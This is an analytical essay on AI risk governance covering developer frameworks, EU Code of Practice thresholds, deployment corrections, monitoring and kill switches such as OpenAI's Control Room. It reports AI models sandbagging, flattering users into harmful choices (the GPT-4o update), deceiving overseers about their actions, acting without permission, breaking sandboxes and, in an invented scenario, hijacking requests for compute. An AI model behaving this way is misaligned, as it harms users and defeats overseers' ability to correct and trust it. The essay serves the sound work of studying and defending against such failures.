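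Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had chosen risks the largest developers were already working on because those companies would accept them easily. Smaller developers would then have to run expensive tests for dangers that outsiders had played little part in defining. Hugging Face has an interest here because it hosts many smaller developers' models, but its suspicion is plausible. The six risks overlapped heavily with those in company frameworks. The final Code went further in the direction Hugging Face disliked by removing large-scale discrimination from the specified risks. Hugging Face had considered it one of the two better-grounded items, but it now appears only among the examples for the wider search.

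The incident records give this objection mixed support. They contain many ordinary harms that fall outside the four named risks. But Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share, which fits poorly with the claim that unintended harm is the main problem. Some of the dangers also look less remote than they did in 2024. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

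A short compulsory list is justified for catastrophes, because waiting for incidents before listing a risk would mean letting a catastrophe happen first. The complaint about effort is still valid, though. A developer has to define measurable levels for the four named risks, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it first has to decide that the risk exists, which creates more work for it, so companies under pressure to release will tend to find few additional risks.

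### How a risk earns a category at OpenAI

OpenAI has published unusually explicit rules for this decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a dangerous ability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely enough to indicate the potential for harm.
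3. **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these abilities in each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

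If an ability doesn't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a "research category". It then studies how the harm might occur and how to measure it, and may later move the category to the tracked list. The five research categories include a model's ability to replicate itself and survive without help, and "sandbagging", which means doing worse in safety tests than in real use. In 2025, OpenAI split the earlier framework's single category for model autonomy into self-improvement, which it now tracks, and two research categories.

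Emotional dependence would probably get neither label. It builds up slowly, people can often recover from it, and it would have to gravely injure thousands of people to count as severe. The fifth criterion excludes most slow, recoverable harms, however many people they affect. That is defensible for a framework about catastrophes, as long as another part of the company is responsible for the harms it leaves out.

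The second criterion, that a risk be measurable, is harder to defend. A danger's severity does not depend on whether anyone can measure it, and new risks are likely to be hard to measure. The research categories reduce this problem, and some come with planned responses. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, for example, it can assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. But placing a risk in a research category does not by itself guarantee that OpenAI will test for it before each release.

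### Persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google

Within six months, one company removed persuasion from its framework and another added it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion fits at least two of the five criteria poorly. A test of whether a model can change one person's mind is weak evidence of whether it can swing an election, and the harm usually builds up over time.

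In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that new tests for this ability included studies with human participants. Google and OpenAI therefore seem to disagree largely about measurement. Google is trying to measure the ability in the model, while OpenAI prefers to watch for campaigns by its users.

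The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps harmful manipulation as one of three areas of misuse. It also introduces "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm, though it sets none for manipulation. These levels are unrelated to OpenAI's tracked categories. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, notes that Google labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and that the April edition was still the newest in late September.

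OpenAI had to bring manipulation back because the Code lists it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, includes harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Its threshold for severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm is, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

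That position fits poorly with the Code, which requires measurable levels for all four specified risks. OpenAI's document has three levels each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It is only a public summary, so the version sent to the AI Office may contain more. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It could use that revision to reconsider where persuasion belongs.

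## Planning responses to risks that were foreseen

Once a company has put a risk on its list, it has to decide what it will do when a model starts to pose that risk. It should decide before the model exists, because later there will be a launch date to protect. Many developers' plans consist of if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an announcement from February 2026, gives the example of biology: if a model becomes able to help create dangerous weapons, then the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. A complete plan needs six things:

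1. a description of how the harm would happen and what prevents it today
2. a measurable sign that a model is removing that obstacle
3. a threshold, with a margin in case the tests are wrong
4. the safeguards that must be ready at the threshold
5. the people who decide whether a model has reached it
6. a schedule for testing again

### Help with biological weapons

The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs on the staff. Such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to create a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those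 of COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if it can take the specialist's place.

For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world where the best AI is from 2023. If the baseline moved forward every year, each model would look harmless compared with its predecessor, and it might be that no model ever crossed the threshold.

Nobody can measure these abilities directly without building a weapon, so testers give the model and its users safer tasks that need similar skills. That makes a margin for error important, and Anthropic's early policy had a numerical one. Tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. New tests were due whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time *t* in years that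 it takes to grow by a factor *k* is:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year, the next test would come after about seven and a half months, and the sixfold margin would last just under ten. A model that narrowly passed would be tested again before the margin ran out. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It dropped the number, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support one.

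Anthropic now gets much of its safety margin from applying safeguards before a model crosses a risk threshold. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model, with almost all biology queries blocked, although it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The blocks also stopped a lot of ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred work in virology and toxicology.

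For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses and tell policymakers about specific threats. It recommends much more for the whole industry, probably including the second-highest of five security levels devised by the think tank RAND, but does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

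At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The weakness is that the people who judge the threshold also run the company that wants to sell the model. The Code of Practice is meant to separate such roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance.

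### The latest judgement on CB-2

In its most recent decision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not crossed CB-2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results from the model's system card, the test report that accompanies it. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

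thezvi agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. It is a fair question. Readers can watch the scores rise from one model to the next without being able to tell how much room is left.

In June Anthropic itself called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that the September decision rested mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to supply expert-level ideas and sound strategic judgement. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human exercises are probably better evidence than automated tests because they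 resemble what an attacker would do, but they are slow and the groups are small.

### Tiers, forecasts and acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the company has also signed the Code of Practice, which asks for much of the same procedure. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer sets tiers of model capability for the four specified risks and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The tiers must include at least one that the current model has not reached, so the developer always has a next step to plan for. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers do not suit them.

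OpenAI publishes three tiers each for weapons and cyberattacks:

| Tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help for experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods |
| 2 | Meaningful help for novices making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
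| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without people |

A model that enabled an expert to develop a new biological threat would reach OpenAI's third tier, but it would cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold only if it could replace the expert. The two companies could therefore give equally capable models different labels, and the AI Office would have to read the definitions to see that the labels differ in meaning.

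The Code also requires developers to estimate, for each tier, when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimates are meant to leave time for building safeguards. If a company needs nine months to secure its model weights for the next tier, and sees a 30 per cent chance of reaching that tier within six, it should start now, even though it will probably have more than six months. Officials can also judge new forecasts by a company's record. If a company has twice predicted two years and taken eight months, they have good reason to doubt its third estimate.

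A developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It has to justify its criteria and include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to act before proceeding. It might restrict access, withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again.

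The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms developers partly define. Since August the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections, but companies need not identify as decisions their choices about what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. This would help most with doubtful cases, where company practice varies. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that rule, Anthropic might well have reached the opposite conclusion in its "much less clear" judgement in June.

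### When other companies already pose the risk

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer proceed with a model, or relax its safeguards, because competitors' models already pose much the same risk. Anthropic justifies having one by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

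If it does, Anthropic's policy also requires the company to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to alert the public and to push for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

The AI Office told the Code's signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German trade outlet Digital Magazin adds that the Office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and interprets this to mean that a company must document which rival model it is comparing itself with. The Office has not yet settled on a method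 for the comparison.

A company may argue that its model adds little risk because a rival's model already has the same ability. This will be hard to show, because a company seldom knows how well a rival's filters work. The argument also lets each of five companies selling similar models justify its own by pointing to the other four. It is much stronger when the ability is already in a model that anyone can download, because nobody can take that model back. The Code's exemption from its security measures rests on the same reasoning. The AI Office could reasonably accept the argument for downloadable models and refuse it when the rival could still withdraw its model.

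### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do to computer networks. The AI Act had already listed finding and exploiting software flaws among the possible dangers of the most powerful models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* suggests that Mythos is good at this because of its broader skill with complex software, and reports claims that even people without security training had used it to build working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt.

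In June, Anthropic released the next version of its model as two products. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while anyone could use Fable 5, which passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters overcautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

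Anthropic has since widened access to both. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust.

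There is some evidence that the head start helped defenders. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of scanning with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. Mozilla is a favourable case, because its browser team is well staffed and it worked closely with Anthropic. The advantage may also be short, since it lasts only until less restricted models catch up. On a test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3 per cent.

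thezvi criticises a different part of the plan. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. thezvi understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. The scaling policy indeed has no cyber threshold. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, and the Code requires tiers for cyber offence, so the risk is not unplanned. Still, someone who read only the company's main safety policy would not have learned what level of hacking ability would lead to a restricted release, or what would end one. The restriction was sensible, but Anthropic had much more freedom to decide its terms than it would have had with a biology threshold.

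### Tests that run out

A test is most useful while models do badly on it, because a low score can rule out a dangerous ability. When every new model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the company's report, notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

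The problem was visible six months earlier, in February, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic admitted that the decision needed more subjective assessments than it would have liked. By then it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports were a reasonable substitute, but an argument about sabotage is much harder for outsiders to check than a score.

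A test can lose its value when models score highly on it, and also when they express suspicion that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Thresholds that move

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the new version better tracked the threat it was worried about. thezvi objects that the new threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. Two weeks after the revision, the company released Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.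 Under the 2025 wording, that admission might have been enough to put the model over the threshold.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic now considers it crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. In July 2026 it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same, for example because a chip shortage halves the pace while AI tools double it. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

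thezvi rejects the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is below this threshold, citing an estimate by METR that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by 3. The estimate concerns a different internal model, and it does not settle the matter, because progress must also reach twice its fastest earlier pace. But a company that says its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" should expect people to distrust close decisions.

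Some of Anthropic's reasons for its revisions are good. Its original threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently was a placeholder, and the company later decided that abilities at that level did not need the stricter safeguards. Fixed tests went out of date. Testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods, so in 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months. At the same time, it disclosed that its latest round of testing had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

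When the company revises a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether models have crossed a threshold. The board has to approve the changes, but it would help more if the company tested the next model against both the old and new wording and published both results. The FDA's advice on changed medical devices follows a similar idea.

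### Safeguards that were missing or switched off

Anthropic's earlier policies paired each capability threshold with required safeguards, and it was still using this scheme in May 2025. Safeguards for more distant thresholds were harder to specify. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In February 2026 it stopped listing specific controls for future levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid", and it now expects developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe.

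The same rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment for cases where the safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it now promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might, although the old version was easy to read as a binding promise. An argument can adapt to threats that nobody foresaw in 2023, but a company cannot check it until someone has written it, whereas it can check in advance whether it has installed a listed control.

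Even a fully specified safeguard can fail if nobody checks where it is running. Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The gap lasted eleven months even though Anthropic had the threshold, the safeguard and a schedule of reviews. A developer could look for such gaps by listing every route to a model and regularly testing each one with a request that the classifiers should block.

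## Detecting and handling risks that were not foreseen

If-then commitments work only for dangers that someone has already identified. The employees who first see an unforeseen harm have no threshold to check it against, and they may not agree that it is a harm.

A plan for unforeseen risks has to be general. It can specify in advance who may act, how fast and with what tools, and use warning signs that many kinds of harm share, such as a jump in complaints. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted this approach from cybersecurity for developers of the most capable models. They recommend training staff to handle behaviour nobody has identified yet, with generic severity levels, temporary measures during an investigation and a clear order of people to call. Staff should also be able to act even when a model has not crossed a preset threshold.

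In one invented scenario, about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop matching users' requests between one and two in the morning, and the share keeps rising. An automatic rule closes the service to all but essential customers once users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system, and its leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The team later discovers that the model itself had been hijacking other people's requests to get more computing power. The 3 per cent rule worked even though nobody knew the cause when it took effect.

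### From noticing a harm to naming it

The response has six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Contain it, which means limiting further harm before anyone knows the cause.
3. Notify the people at risk, the customers who depend on the product and any authority the law names.
4. Diagnose the cause.
5. Correct it, and test the repair before restoring full service.
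6. Decide whether the harm needs its own risk category or only a new test.

Suppose a nurse finds that the hospital's triage tool has been agreeing with patients who want to stop their medication. The firm could make the tool refuse all questions about medicines that afternoon. This would also block harmless questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food, but it would give the firm time to find the cause. Meanwhile, the hospital would need to know which patients the tool had agreed with.

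An investigation can establish what caused an incident only if someone kept records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's concern that by the time a provider learns of an incident, evidence of what led up to it is often scattered or overwritten. The Commission therefore wants providers to keep such records continuously.

Few companies seem to have rehearsed how they would handle an unforeseen risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing incident response models do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for playbooks on decisions such as when to stop fine-tuning, cut off customers' access or return to an older version of a model, and for exercises to test the playbooks before companies rely on them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular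 tabletop simulations for developers, cloud companies and government agencies, partly so that staff remember past close calls.

### Rollback, access limits, feature removal and shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions a developer can place on a released model "deployment corrections". A developer can combine these restrictions, for example by blocking public access while keeping access open for emergency services.

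| Correction | When it suits an unexplained harm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The trouble began with an update | The older version may have the same fault |
| Access limits, such as blocked accounts or a cap on requests | A few users cause the harm, or it grows with volume | Honest heavy users lose service, and attackers can open new accounts |
| Feature removal, such as switching off a tool or a type of output | The harm comes through one function | Harmless uses of the function stop too |
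| Shutdown | Nobody knows the cause and the harm could be severe | Every product built on the model stops working |

Google removed a feature in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after a problem with the results. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer to shut down a model that thousands of products use. They advise developers to agree on fallbacks with customers beforehand and to exempt emergency corrections from uptime guarantees. For the triage tool, the fallback could be the previous version or a nurse with a paper form.

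Restoring an old model does not undo what the new one did, which matters most for agents because they may have moved money or deleted files. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses "rollback" for reversing an agent's actions, such as mistaken payments, and discusses software that can return to a saved state. A bank might be able to reverse a payment, but no one can take back information that a recipient has already read in an email.

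Developers' promises to use these corrections are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25 per cent for its policy on halting development, because the company promised to pause "when necessary" without stating what would trigger a pause. The criticism is fair for named risks. No list of triggers can cover every unforeseen risk, but a developer can still publish who will decide whether to act, how quickly they will decide, and what customers should expect in the meantime.

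Most of these corrections stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see requests, block users, filter answers or replace the version. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework for this reason. The developer also loses this control if someone steals the weights. It can still take down the download page, publish a warning and offer a safer version, which careful users will install, but it cannot make others switch.

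Cloud companies could do more, since most large-scale use runs in their data centres and they can suspend a customer's machines. But they cannot stop someone from running a small model on a laptop. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore do well to offer it through its own service first, while it can still withdraw the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied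 that it was proud of them for speaking the truth. It told another user, after an hour of conversation, that they were a messenger from God.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, reward signals determine which answers count as successes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

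The update did well in nearly every check before release. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release covered mostly harm by malicious users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

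OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules told its models not to flatter people. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but the pre-release checks did not yet cover it. The update had good test results, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

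The A/B test was a particularly poor check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to cause the problem, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had cut safety testing time that month, according to the Financial Times, and had just removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The shorter testing may have mattered, but removing persuasion probably didn't, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds would not detect one that agrees with whatever they already think.

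OpenAI responded quickly. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced staff to act. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. It helped that the old version was still available and that the flattery was ridiculous enough for users to post it online. A subtler change in the same direction could have lasted for months.

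Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told users that they had received sycophantic answers. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained the rollback and promised fixes. A general announcement is enough for someone whose business idea received too much praise, but someone who stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice needed a direct message.

### The new launch rule and what followed

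On 2 May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a release, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Georgetown Law found in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

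Tests for this harm came gradually. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million people using ChatGPT in April 2025, but only about 15 people in a trial with 10,000 users.

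OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable answers on an automated test of emotional reliance rose from 51 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 98 per cent for the October version. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers. They judged different conversations against a different baseline, and across all the mental health topics they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the automated score probably overstates how fully the problem has been solved.

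Emotional reliance thus got a compulsory test without becoming a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, whose criteria it probably would not meet. This was a sensible result for the sixth step, because a test before each release addresses a recurring fault in one company's product. A legal category makes more sense if the same harm keeps appearing at several companies and no existing duty covers it.

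Withdrawing the whole model proved much harder than withdrawing one update. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after complaints from paying users, some of whom preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model each day. Even then, it stayed available to software developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions over the decision to retire the model. Futurism counted nearly a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI centred on GPT-4o.

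In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision fits the rule of May 2025. But this time the tests detected the fault, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a model only because its testers were uneasy.

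### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A developer may also need to stop an unreleased model. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

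*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room is used to stop research jobs. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A monitoring system stops a job by withdrawing that permission. If Control Room fails, every request is refused until it recovers. Because the check does not depend on the code of individual experiments, researchers cannot accidentally leave it out.

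The switch suits unforeseen harms because people can use it without knowing what has gone wrong, but someone still has to decide to use it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI introduced after an earlier pause in August. Automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, they must pause the run. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin. That is quick for a committee decision, but slow compared with the speed of software. Still, the rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is a good approach to a danger that nobody yet understands.

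OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that these new requirements slow its releases.

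### Monitoring real use

Staff use can reveal a model's harms before they reach the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests. But a software company's staff are unlikely to use a chat assistant as a lonely teenager would, so developers also have to monitor their models after release.

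The Code of Practice requires signatories to follow media reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents. Digital Magazin reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories they can analyse how people use a model as part of their monitoring and use the findings in their risk assessments. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, and Mondaq reports that some of the questions concerned monitoring after release. In serious cases the Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

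Automated monitors mostly find the problems they were designed to find. OpenAI could count signs of emotional attachment only after it had defined them. Anomaly detection, which flags conversations that differ from the usual pattern, needs no such definition, but most unusual conversations are harmless. Complaints are often more informative, provided someone reads them together. One patient's complaint about a tool's medication advice looks like an isolated mistake, but forty such complaints in a week suggest that the tool has changed.

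Monitoring also takes substantial computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts the extra computation for OpenAI's research monitoring at about 20 per cent of the model use it covers. Reading customers' conversations also raises privacy problems, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest limiting with encryption tools.

### Employees with doubts

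OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong before any measurement showed it. O'Brien and colleagues point to a practice that gives such people more power. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Amazon similarly lets customer service agents withdraw a faulty product from sale. An AI company could let any expert tester delay a release by a few days and require whoever overrules the tester to give written reasons.

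Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report dangers that the law already describes. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The Code of Practice goes somewhat further by asking signatories not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

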